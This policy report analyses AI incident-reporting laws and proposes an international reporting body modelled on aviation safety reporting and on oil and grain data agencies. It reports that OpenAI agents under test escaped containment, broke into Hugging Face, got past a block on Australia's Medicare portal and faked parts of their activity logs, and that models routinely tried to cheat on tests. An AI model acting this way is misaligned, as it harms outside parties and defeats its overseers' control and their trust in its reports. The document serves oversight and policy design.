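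Accounts of the timing differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* puts both the escape and the break-in in late July, which is when the public learned of OpenAI's role. The company's own chronology, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report, is more precise:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
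|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI, by late May |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes testing | Security staff, who do not know that agents are communicating |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but nobody knows whose agents were responsible |
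| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | OpenAI does not suspect its own agents |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and they find they are investigating the same stolen credentials | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

The break-in was an incident under the OECD's definition because it harmed another company's property. The unauthorised internet access in May was at least a hazard, and it could also have been a near miss, depending on what the agents did once online.

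The breach was apparently not reportable under California's law, though it came close. Nobody was hurt, which rules out three of the four categories of reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena consider the first two conditions of the fourth, on deception, arguable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and although they were in a test, it was designed to measure their hacking skills, not to see whether they would attack a real company. The condition about increased catastrophic risk seemed hardest to meet, because the damage fell so far short of the statute's 50 casualties or $1 billion. Mission Local reported that a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

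He gave that answer 16 days before the most relevant evidence came out. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research organisation METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The case for the fourth category is therefore stronger than it was in July, though still not certain. The breach also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the laws, that a developer or regulator often has to investigate an event before knowing whether anyone must report it.

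It is harder to tell whether EU rules covered the break-in. The main model was built for internal research and probably fell outside the AI Act. But OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, and the EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. Whether this breach was serious enough is debatable.

Even a clear definition would not have settled when the reporting period began. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. OpenAI announced the incident publicly before both. But if what the internal team saw in late May had been reportable, California's deadline would have passed in mid-June, nearly a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI says the people handling the July outage did not know about the message board, and it has since written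 clearer rules for passing concerns upward. A reporting rule should specify whose knowledge counts. Counting any employee's knowledge is safest, because it gives a company a reason to make sure that warnings reach the people responsible for reporting.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. When the portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way around the block and read both public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records.

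That article gives the date as 18 June. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which summarises documents the government later tabled in parliament, puts the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face breach, and its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, during that review. The company told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

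Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days and could begin to protect itself, but the Australian government did not learn of its breach for almost three months, and then only because OpenAI went looking for old cases. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

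The Medicare case caused less damage than the Hugging Face breach, but it is a better argument for international reporting. Under the laws in the table, reports go to an authority, and none of those provisions requires a developer to tell a victim in another country. A shorter deadline would not have been enough either, because the email went unread for over a day and the news then took another week to reach the officials who coordinate cybersecurity. Each country would need a contact point staffed at all hours, and developers would need to know how to reach it.

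California's government has accepted that its definition is too narrow. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI has also asked the state to toughen the law. But the Office of Emergency Services fairly points out that SB 53 was never supposed to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If the threshold drops, somebody will have to sort many more reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how to do this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

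### Lessons from aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

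The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of it because the agency that received their reports could also suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives around 100,000 reports a year. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings.

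Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary incident reporting. NASA's system is voluntary, but airlines must notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents. In the EU, pilots, controllers and engineers must report listed types of dangerous occurrences within 72 hours and can report anything else voluntarily.

The events of 2026 support using both mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI as well. OpenAI's voluntary account of the Hugging Face breach was far more detailed than a report under SB 53, which must include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. But the public learned from Reuters, not OpenAI, that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation, which covered only 18 days and did not assess how well the company's safeguards and response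 had worked. It makes sense to require reports whenever a model harms an outsider or escapes the environment meant to contain it, and to rely on voluntary reports for lesser events.

Companies may not report incidents even when the law requires it. The chair of the California assembly committee that held the August hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A company that files no reports may have had no qualifying incidents, or it may have interpreted the definition narrowly enough to exclude those it had.

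**Regulator or separate recipient.** An international body could not fine a company or withdraw its licence, so it would be closer to NASA, which collects aviation safety reports, than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation. This would be an advantage as long as the body's members could not use the reports for enforcement. It would also be a weakness, because the body could not demand missing details. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to be able to investigate for this reason. The best split is probably for national authorities to receive the mandatory reports and pass them on, and for the international body to receive voluntary ones directly.

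**Protection from punishment.** A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation some other way. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. AI companies have no similar protection. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose more face more scrutiny.

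Immunity suits AI companies less well than pilots, because a pilot risks a livelihood, while a large company can afford a fine and might use immunity to excuse carelessness. A narrower protection would be better. Authorities could not use a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, but they could still punish the company on evidence from elsewhere, and no protection would apply once an outsider had been harmed. Employees have a stronger claim to full protection because their position is much like a pilot's. OpenAI's staff saw the early signs in May, and an outside channel would have let them take the warning elsewhere if it had stalled inside the company. California's reporting portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts confidential reports from the public as well as developers, but only for critical safety incidents and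 developers' summaries of internal risk assessments.

**Near misses.** TWA could have learned from the United crew's escape but never heard about it. AI developers could learn from each other's near misses, and there is some reason to think they need to, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's.

If every attempt by an AI model to cheat counted as a near miss, developers would have to file millions of reports, too many for anyone to read. Aircraft rarely come close to hitting terrain, but METR found that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. A workable rule would require individual reports only when a model got past a safeguard meant to contain it, and let developers report the rest as totals. The unauthorised internet access in May would have required its own report, while a failed attempt to look up a test answer would only be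 counted in the totals.

**Feedback to reporters.** NASA publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from recent reports and sends alerts about urgent hazards, so pilots can see that reporting makes a difference. The AI laws offer developers much less. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will send the governor and the legislature an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due in 2028. Because a model can go out of date in months, an international body should aim to send developers a short warning within days, leaving out the company's name and anything that would help an attacker.

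### Counts and rates

Once reports start to arrive, people will want to know whether AI is becoming safer and which company is the safest. The number of reports cannot answer either question. It depends on four things:

reports = amount of AI activity × incidents per unit of activity × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 incidents in one year, and the developer notices 20 of them and reports all 20. The next year, with the same amount of activity, the agents cause 75 incidents, but better monitoring catches 40% of them, so the developer files 30 reports. Reports have risen by half even though incidents have fallen by a quarter. Similarly, the Medicare case happened in June but became a known incident in August, after OpenAI searched its old records following the Hugging Face breach.

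A large share of harm can go unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed older patients. Staff often had not realised that they should report the event.

Comparing companies also requires a measure of how much their systems are used. If one developer reports 40 incidents in 10 million hours of agent use and another reports 20 in 2 million, the first has twice as many incidents but a much lower rate (4 per million hours, compared with 10). Aviation uses flights or flying hours, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Hours of agent use are a rough unit, since some agents do in a minute what others do in a day. Another option is the computing power used to run models. The compute register described earlier covers only training, so developers would have to report their total use separately.

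Even with a good measure of activity, a reporting body would not know what share of incidents is noticed. One way to estimate this share is to plant known violations in a sample of an agent's logs and see how many the developer's monitoring catches. Until someone does this regularly, the body should use its reports to learn from incidents and avoid publishing rankings.

### What existing databases cover

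Several public databases already collect AI incidents, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, lets anyone submit a report. Editors check each submission and group reports about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan and sort news articles from around the world. It finds many more cases than volunteers could, but checks each one less. AIAAIC, an independent project, collects both incidents and wider controversies about AI.

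These databases are good at tracking harm that the public can see, such as deepfakes, wrongful arrests after a faulty face match, and crashes of self-driving cars. They can also show which problems reporters cover, although a rise in cases may only mean more coverage. They are weaker in countries with little press freedom or few technology reporters, and they usually miss harms too small to make the news.

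For frontier AI, the biggest gap in the public incident databases is information that companies keep to themselves. No news-based database could have listed the Medicare breach during the 97 days between the event and its announcement. A database could have listed the Hugging Face intrusion from 16 July, but it could not have named OpenAI's models until five days later. News articles also rarely include how a developer discovered a problem or which safeguards it had switched off. Confidential reports would supply these details, so a reporting body would do better to link its records to the public databases than to build another collection of news reports.

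### A specimen form and severity scale

The form below combines California's four items with the questions that Arnold and Llerena think a government would need to ask about the Hugging Face breach. Some of those questions come from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. The example entries use information that OpenAI and METR later made public.

A developer would file a short first notice within 72 hours, a deadline that New York's law will soon impose on the companies it covers. The full report could follow within 60 days. Arnold and Llerena argue that many events, including this breach, do not need a detailed report quickly, and that the people fixing the problem should be free to focus on that. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after linking its agents to the break-in, so 60 days should be realistic even for a complicated case.

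| Field | Specimen entry | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter, and laws under which the event is reportable | OpenAI; voluntary report | First notice |
| Incident, near miss or other hazard | Incident | First notice |
| What happened, in plain words | Agents under test reached the internet without permission and broke into another company's systems | First notice |
| Date the harm began, and date the developer discovered it | 11 July; 20 July | First notice |
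| Who was harmed, and when the developer told them | Hugging Face, 20 July | First notice |
| Whether the harm is continuing | No | First notice |
| Models involved, with run numbers from the compute register | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | First notice |
| Internal or public use | Internal evaluation | First notice |
| Safeguards in place, and any switched off | Isolated test environment; reduced safeguards on the models | Full report |
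| Instructions and incentives | A hacking test that included tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved | Full report |
| How the developer found out | A security alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began | Full report |
| Earlier warning signs | Staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May | Full report |
| Repairs, and conditions for restarting | Research model shut down; closer monitoring before similar work resumes | Full report |
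| Total agent use in the same period | Hours of use, for calculating rates | Full report |
| Severity | Harm 3, control 3 | First notice, revised in the full report |

The run number would connect an incident to the model's entry in the compute register, so analysts could see whether other models share its parent model. The form leaves out how the agents broke in. Developers should send those details directly to the companies that can repair the flaws, because a central file of working attacks would be an obvious target for theft.

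Developers should tell victims about harm from a model as soon as they know of it, without waiting for either report or for agreement on whether the event was serious.

The severity scale adapts the nuclear industry's international scale, which runs from 0 to 7. The nuclear scale reflects both how badly a plant's safety barriers failed and how much harm resulted, so a near miss can get a high rating. The version below rates the two separately.

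| Level | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Safeguards worked as intended |
| 1 | Limited to the developer's own systems | One safeguard failed and another stopped the model |
| 2 | Minor harm to an outsider, such as access to non-sensitive files | The model went beyond its limits; the developer noticed within a day and stopped it |
| 3 | Someone injured, or an outsider's main systems compromised | The developer took more than a day to notice |
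| 4 | Someone killed, or critical infrastructure seriously disrupted | The developer knew but could not stop the model for more than a day |
| 5 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | The developer has no working way to stop the model |

An event that reached level 4 on either rating would need a first notice within 24 hours. Events at level 1 or below could go into a quarterly summary, unless a model had escaped its test environment. If a person deliberately misused a model, the control rating would measure how quickly the developer noticed and cut off the user.

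The Medicare breach would score 2 for harm and 3 for control. Marles could still call the impact minor, and the control score would reflect the nearly eight weeks OpenAI took to find out what its agent had done.

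## How commodity data agencies work, and where AI differs

Governments already send regular figures on oil, gas and grain to international bodies. These commodity data agencies are an obvious model for an AI reporting body because countries that distrust one another have filled in the same forms for years. The agencies differ in what they do with the figures. The International Energy Agency (IEA) can call on its members to act when its data show an oil shortage. The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) publishes oil and gas figures and leaves others to act on them. The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) brings officials together to discuss what the grain figures mean.

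### The International Energy Agency

A group of oil-consuming countries founded the IEA in November 1974, after the 1973 oil shock. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (text as amended in 2022, Likumi.lv), set up a permanent information system with two parts. One part covers oil companies' ownership, finances, investments, production, stocks, costs and prices. The other covers what the IEA needs to know in an emergency, including each country's consumption, reserves, transport and plans for cutting demand.

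Each government must make sure that the oil companies in its territory give it the required information, and then pass it to the IEA, so companies do not have to report to the agency directly. The treaty exempts some things from company reporting, including patents, manufacturing processes, individual sales, customer lists and geological maps. An AI reporting body could adopt this list almost unchanged, since a developer's training methods are much like a manufacturing process.

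Most of the figures now arrive through a monthly questionnaire. The IEA's *Monthly Oil Statistics (MOS) questionnaire* (2026) is due on the 25th of each month and covers the month before last. For example, governments send their March figures by 25 May. They report production, trade and stocks for crude oil and a long list of products, and break down imports by country of origin and exports by destination.

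The IEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, check the returns and publish the results every month. According to the IEA's *Monthly Oil Data Service* (2022), only OECD countries fill in this survey. For the rest of the world, the Secretariat relies on governments, companies and other sources, some of them slow. It fills gaps with estimates, even for OECD countries. In August 2022, the IEA (2022) listed Greece's data as estimated for the first five months of that year and Israel's as estimated for every month since January 2010.

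### The 7% trigger

The IEA's founders wanted the data so they could share out oil in a crisis. Under Article 13 of the treaty, emergency measures begin when the members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their average daily consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7%, and members with more than their share of the remaining oil must supply those with less.

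Suppose the members together use 40 million barrels a day and lose 3 million, or 7.5%. A 7% cut in consumption saves 2.8 million barrels a day. The remaining 0.2 million comes from emergency reserves, with each country contributing in proportion to the reserves it has promised to hold. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. A separate rule helps a single country whose loss would cut its consumption by more than 7%.

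The Secretariat starts the process by making a formal finding that supplies have fallen, or will fall, by the required amount. It must consult oil companies first. The next steps have short deadlines:

1. A committee of senior officials meets within 48 hours to check the data.
2. It reports to the governing board within another 48 hours.
3. The board meets within 48 hours of receiving the report.
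4. The board has a final 48 hours to stop or change the measures, which needs a special majority of votes. If it does nothing, the measures stand and members have 15 days to carry them out.

Members must start to act no more than eight days after the sequence begins. Governments agreed in advance on what would count as an emergency, so the response goes ahead unless they agree not to respond. Any member can also ask the Secretariat to make a finding, and can take the matter to the committee if the Secretariat hasn't made one within 72 hours.

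The IEA has since added more flexible arrangements for releasing stocks and cutting demand (IEA, 2013). It made a collective decision of this kind in 2026, after war in the Middle East nearly stopped oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. On 11 March, all 32 member countries agreed to release 400 million barrels (IEA, 2026). The release was the agency's sixth joint one and equalled about 20 days of the strait's normal traffic. By 15 March, members had committed about 412 million barrels, two-thirds of it from government stocks (IEA, 2026).

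Officially, prices do not trigger a release. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes the system as a response to short-term losses of supply and "not a tool for price intervention". Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026) reported that governments were trying to contain a price spike with the March decision. Both accounts can be true, since a loss of supply usually raises prices. But the difference between them shows why a trigger should be defined by something like the percentage of barrels lost, which does not depend on anyone's motives.

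### The oil and gas data initiative

JODI grew out of the volatile oil prices of the late 1990s, which energy ministers blamed partly on poor statistics. Six organisations launched it as an experiment in April 2001, including the IEA, whose members mostly buy oil, and OPEC, whose members sell it. According to JODI's manual for national statisticians, the original aim was to find out how many countries could report monthly, and the first form required only 42 figures. Within a year, more than 70 countries accounting for 90% of world supply and demand were taking part.

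The organisations opened the database to the public in 2005. They later extended the oil form to 126 figures and released a natural gas database in 2014, according to the IEA's *Joint Organisations Data Initiative*. Anyone can use the data for free, including traders, companies and governments outside the scheme.

By the 25th of every month, each country submits a form covering the previous two months to whichever of the organisations it belongs to. OECD countries do not have to report separately, because the database uses the figures they have already given the IEA in its more detailed survey, as JODI's *Colour code assessment approach by IEA* explains.

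JODI's organisations treat each country's submission as official, so they do not change it or estimate missing figures, and the corresponding cells in the database stay empty. National statisticians, however, may estimate figures before they submit them. In one of the manual's examples, a company that usually produces 19% of a country's diesel misses the deadline, and its two competitors report a combined 2,075 thousand tonnes. Assuming this is 81% of the total, the total is about 2,562 thousand tonnes and the missing company's output is about 487 thousand. Three other methods give estimates between 450 and 481 thousand tonnes.

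JODI cannot punish a country that fails to report, so it relies on embarrassment. It publicly rates countries on whether they submit every month and on time. A country gets a smiley face if it sends all six forms in a six-month period, and a "less reliable" rating if it sends fewer than four.

### The grain data system

The G20 created the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011, after food prices had surged twice in four years. Governments had made the first surge worse by suddenly restricting exports, often without knowing how much grain there was. AMIS covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosts its staff, and other international bodies help to run it. FAO's *The Agricultural Market Information System* (2012) describes it as a platform rather than a new international organisation.

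The members are the G20, Spain and seven other large producers or traders. Together they account for roughly 80–90% of the world market in the four crops. A named official in each country regularly submits estimates of supply and use through a password-protected page that shows only that country's entries. The staff review the figures before publishing them.

AMIS handles gaps and errors differently from JODI. Its staff put all the figures on a common basis, estimate what a country could not supply and filter out possible political bias, according to Rural 21's *AMIS* (2023), an article by the system's project manager, Denis Drechsler. This probably makes the results more useful, but members have to trust the staff to change their numbers. In September, AMIS (2026) also printed its own estimates for each crop beside those of the US Department of Agriculture and the International Grains Council,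 an intergovernmental body, so that readers could compare them.

The results go to the public and to senior officials. The public gets a free market report most months, and in July AMIS (2026) used it to model how the Hormuz crisis would affect farm markets. The officials meet in a Rapid Response Forum when food supplies seem at risk. They can't order anyone to sell grain, but they can discuss export bans before their governments impose them.

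### Why the figures are checkable

All three agencies can check what governments tell them because oil and grain have to go somewhere. A country's figures for a month should fit the same equation:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − use = closing stock

A small example for oil:

| | Million barrels |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50 |
| Plus production | 20 |
| Plus imports | 35 |
| Minus exports | 10 |
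| Minus use | 48 |
| Closing stock | 47 |

If the country reports that its tanks hold 52 million barrels, five million are unexplained. It might have imported more or used less than it reported, or measured the tanks badly. The equation cannot show which figure is wrong, but other countries' reports may help. If its suppliers report shipping 40 million barrels there, the import figure is probably wrong.

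Real data rarely balance exactly, and JODI's manual suggests rechecking them when the gap exceeds 5%. In its example, a country's refineries should have received 3,778 thousand tonnes of crude oil but reported only 3,550, a gap of 6.4% of the reported figure. The statistician should review all the figures and may still submit them if no mistake turns up.

The balance does not catch careful omissions. If a country leaves out five million barrels of production and five million barrels of use, its figures will still add up. The balance is best at catching mistakes, and lies that change only one figure.

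A report on a training run is harder to check in this way because it is not part of a larger account. The specimen compute form allows only one cross-check, against the compute providers' chip-hours, and this check proves little when a developer owns its data centres.

### Testing the comparison

Commodity data agencies depend on several features of oil and grain that their designers could take for granted. The table compares these features with those of AI chips, training runs and incidents.

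| Premise | Chips | Training runs | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good is uniform | Roughly, after conversion | In FLOP, but not in ability | No |
| It is used up | No, though chip time is | No | Does not apply |
| Many firms supply it | No | No | Few developers, many users |
| Publication calms markets | Uncertain | Uncertain, and could speed up a race | Calm is the wrong aim |
| Importers share an interest in openness | Partly | Weakly | Mostly |
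| Past figures predict future needs | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |

Like AI chips, oil is not uniform. The IEA's questionnaire describes the properties of crude oil as "highly variable" and takes five pages to define the products that countries must report. Governments convert barrels into tonnes using the oil's actual density and state which conversion factor they used. Statisticians could similarly convert each type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

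Training runs are harder to compare, even though they can all be measured in FLOP. A tonne of a given type of crude contains as much energy as it did in 1974, but training keeps getting more efficient, so even a perfectly accurate series of compute totals would understate how fast models were improving. Incidents have no common unit, so counting the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches as two incidents would not help a government judge how worried to be.

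Oil and grain balances also depend on consumption, because oil that people burn and grain that they eat are subtracted from the supply. A chip still exists after a training run, so a balance of chips would show how much capacity a country has but not how anyone used it. Chip time is closer to a commodity, because an hour when a chip sits idle can't be used later.

Trained models are the least like oil, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and a thief who does so leaves the original in place. An oil agency might notice a missing tanker in its figures, but the theft of a frontier model would not change a compute register, so only an incident report would reveal it.

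**The number of suppliers** matters because agencies use some companies' figures to estimate others'. According to JODI's manual, these estimation methods fail if the missing company dominates the market. The AI industry is unusually concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counted one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers of each item that nuclear exporters control. He expected oversight of frontier AI to focus on five to ten large companies, each capable of a frontier training run only once or twice a year.

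The small number of frontier developers makes collection easier, since a reporting body could identify them all, but it makes gaps much worse. If one of five developers does not report, the other four's figures would not help anyone estimate the size of its latest run, which could be half the size of theirs or ten times larger. National totals would also reveal confidential figures. In a country with two frontier developers, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find its rival's.

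Incidents come from more places, because any business that uses an AI agent can have one. But the developer usually holds the best records, as the Medicare case showed, so a missing report from a large developer would still leave a serious gap.

Supporters of commodity data believe that publication calms markets. A government that does not know how much grain the world has may ban exports as a precaution, and the ban may frighten its neighbours into doing the same. Good figures should prevent this. Drechsler argues that they did, because governments imposed fewer and shorter trade restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine than in the earlier food crises. But he runs AMIS, and governments may have learned from their earlier mistakes. Food prices still rose sharply in 2021–22, and he concedes that AMIS cannot prevent such a surge.

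The argument is even weaker for AI. Publishing figures on chips or training runs would calm a government that had overestimated its rival and alarm one that had underestimated it. The specimen compute report also starts before the training run does, so a competitor that saw it could immediately start planning a bigger run. A reporting body could avoid some of this by sharing details of planned runs only with governments, or by publishing them after the runs finish. Incident reports should sometimes alarm readers, since a warning has probably failed if it doesn't worry any developers.

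The IEA began as a group of oil-consuming countries that depended on imports and had a shared interest in openness. They wanted to know about the same suppliers. They had also promised to share oil in an emergency, so each had reason to care whether the others' reserves were real.

Countries that use frontier AI without building it are in a somewhat similar position. Barbados and Australia would both benefit from knowing about incidents in American laboratories. This shared interest would not be enough to make a compute register work, because the countries that hold most of the information are rivals. Chip buyers also compete with each other when supplies are short, and a country that gets around export controls has a strong reason to hide how many chips it has.

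JODI is the more encouraging precedent because exporters joined it too. Ministers from exporting and importing countries thought bad data was making prices unstable, and instability hurt them all. An AI body would need something that the United States and China both want to know about in time. Incidents are a better candidate than training compute. According to an article in IPS Journal, the two countries are reportedly already working on an emergency mechanism for AI.

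Commodity agencies also assume that **the future will resemble the past**. The IEA's 7% trigger compares current supply with consumption over four recent quarters. JODI's manual tells statisticians to double-check any figure that has grown or shrunk more than it did in the previous twelve months. In its example, a country's total demand for oil products never changed by more than 7.3% from one month to the next.

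Chip sales are much less steady. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) raised its 2025 growth forecast by about seven percentage points in a few months, to 22%. WSTS is an industry body that compiles chip sales, so it had better data than most forecasters. I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 29.8% YoY in November* reported that sales in November 2025 were almost 30% higher than a year earlier. These statistics are in dollars and cover all kinds of chips, so a reporting body could not use them to work out how much AI computing power anyone had bought.

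Training compute has grown faster than any commodity. Belfield estimated that GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 and thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. An automatic check for unusual growth would therefore flag nearly every new frontier run. Past incidents are also a poor guide to future ones, since a more capable model can cause harm in ways that earlier models could not.

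### What an AI body could copy

JODI's modest beginning is the most useful thing for an AI body to copy. Its founders began with 42 figures and simple definitions, accepted that the first data would be poor, and tripled the length of the form only once countries were used to it. The specimen compute report has twelve entries, but an AI body could start with just the planned training compute, the counting method and the developer's name, which would be enough to find out who was willing to report.

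Regular questionnaires would also help with incidents, which do not follow a monthly cycle. A quarterly form would require a named officer to enter a zero if there were no incidents, which would make a developer's silence easier to interpret. Officers would be less likely to overlook a borderline case if they had to sign a statement that no incidents had occurred. The body could then rate developers and countries on punctuality, as JODI does, without ranking them on safety.

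Leaving missing compute figures blank, as JODI does, is safer than estimating them, as the IEA does. With only a handful of developers, an official estimate for one of them could be badly wrong, and readers might mistake it for the developer's own number. The body could still print outside researchers' estimates next to the blank, much as AMIS prints three sets of crop figures.

**A trusted secretariat** is harder to copy than a reporting form. The IEA has had decades to build its reputation and still has trouble with countries outside its membership. The IEA's *statement about oil market report data* acknowledged reports that OPEC+, a group of oil exporters, planned to stop using the agency's monthly report as an outside source. The IEA responded by making its monthly figures on the group's production public. A body whose only members were the United States and its allies could expect similar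 treatment from China.

The secretariat would also depend heavily on a few governments. AMIS (2025) noted in December that several reports "essential for market transparency" had resumed after the US government shutdown ended. Unlike grain markets, a compute register would have few other sources during a shutdown, because so many of the leading developers are in the United States.

### What does not carry over

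Oil and grain prices give analysts an independent check on official figures. If a government reports full storage tanks while local prices double, analysts know something is wrong. AI chip prices might also reveal a shortage, but dangerous training runs and near misses have no market price, so a reporting body would have no daily signal that its data were out of date.

The IEA can also respond to a shortage because its members keep oil stocks, which must equal 90 days of net imports (IEA, 2025). In March 2026, members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency reserves. Governments have no comparable reserve to release after an AI breaks out of its test environment. They could ask developers to slow down, which would be closer to the IEA's compulsory cuts in demand. But the oil treaty set in advance how much each country would cut, whereas no government has agreed what its developers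 would have to stop doing.

The harm from an oil shortage is roughly proportional to its size. Losing six million barrels a day is about twice as bad as losing three million, so a percentage loss is a sensible trigger for government action. Harm from AI is not proportional to training compute or the number of incidents. Ten training runs of the same size might produce ordinary models, and an eleventh might produce one that attacks another company. A single serious incident can also matter more than a thousand small ones. A rule that governments must act when reported incidents rise by 7% would mostly give developers a reason to detect fewer incidents.

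An AI body could adopt the oil treaty's timetable without the percentage. If its staff found that an incident had reached level 4 on the severity scale, member governments would have to meet within 48 hours. But unless they had already agreed on a response, the rule would only guarantee that they met.

Commodity statistics generally have no real counterpart to AI incidents. Nobody produces, stores or trades incidents, and the useful part of a report is usually the account of what went wrong. Aviation incident reporting is a better guide to collecting these accounts. The oil and grain agencies are more helpful on compute, where the problem is getting comparable numbers from governments and companies that would rather not provide them.

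### The IEA as a model and as a source

Plans for an AI body rarely use the IEA as their model. Mulgan and colleagues based their observatory on the IPCC. Belfield chose the IAEA, partly because frontier AI, like nuclear energy, depends on large, expensive and visible equipment from a few suppliers. His agency would monitor safety rules and eventually inspect data centres, which goes well beyond collecting statistics. The article in IPS Journal cites the IEA only to show that governments can set up an institution quickly in a crisis. It calls for mandatory risk registries but doesn't work out an information system like the IEA's.

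The IEA has started to collect data about AI itself. In June 2025 it launched an Energy and AI Observatory, an online platform with figures on running and planned data centres worldwide and the electricity they use. The IEA set it up to help governments plan power supplies. The observatory also collects examples of companies using AI to run energy systems. For 2026 the agency planned more detailed data, a survey of how the energy industry uses AI and a special report on AI and energy security.

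Energy and technology companies contribute to the observatory as partners, according to the IEA's description in The Living Library. This arrangement is looser than the oil system, which requires governments to obtain figures from companies. As a result, the data are incomplete, and the IEA calls the data on planned data centres patchy.

Even so, a reporting body could use electricity figures to estimate roughly the most computing a site can do. The example model from earlier needed 10,000 chips for about 70 days. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run would need a steady 14 megawatts and use about 24 gigawatt-hours. A developer could not have trained the model at a site with a five-megawatt connection in that time.

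Electricity use would reveal much less about training at a larger site. A 100-megawatt data centre could hold seven such runs at once, or none if its chips were being used to answer customers' questions, and its electricity use would be the same in both cases.

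## Keeping reports confidential and checking that they are true

AI developers will tell a reporting body more if fewer people can read what they send, but seeing the evidence behind the body's figures would help everyone else trust it. No rule fully satisfies both sides. The best a body can do is decide who may read each field of a report, and check the confidential fields well enough that outsiders have some reason to believe them.

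*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers to rank ways of improving AI security. Trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence came second in importance, after a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage.

### Who can read what

A reporting body has three groups of readers: its own staff (the secretariat), member governments and the public. The table shows what each group would see of the main fields in the two specimen forms. A range is an interval such as "10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP", which would cover the example model.

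| Field | Secretariat | Member governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Exact figure, before the run | Range, before the run | Nothing until the run ends |
| Actual training compute | Exact figure | Range | Range, on release or a year after the run, whichever comes first |
| Data centres used, and chip-hours at each | Full record | Country only | Nothing |
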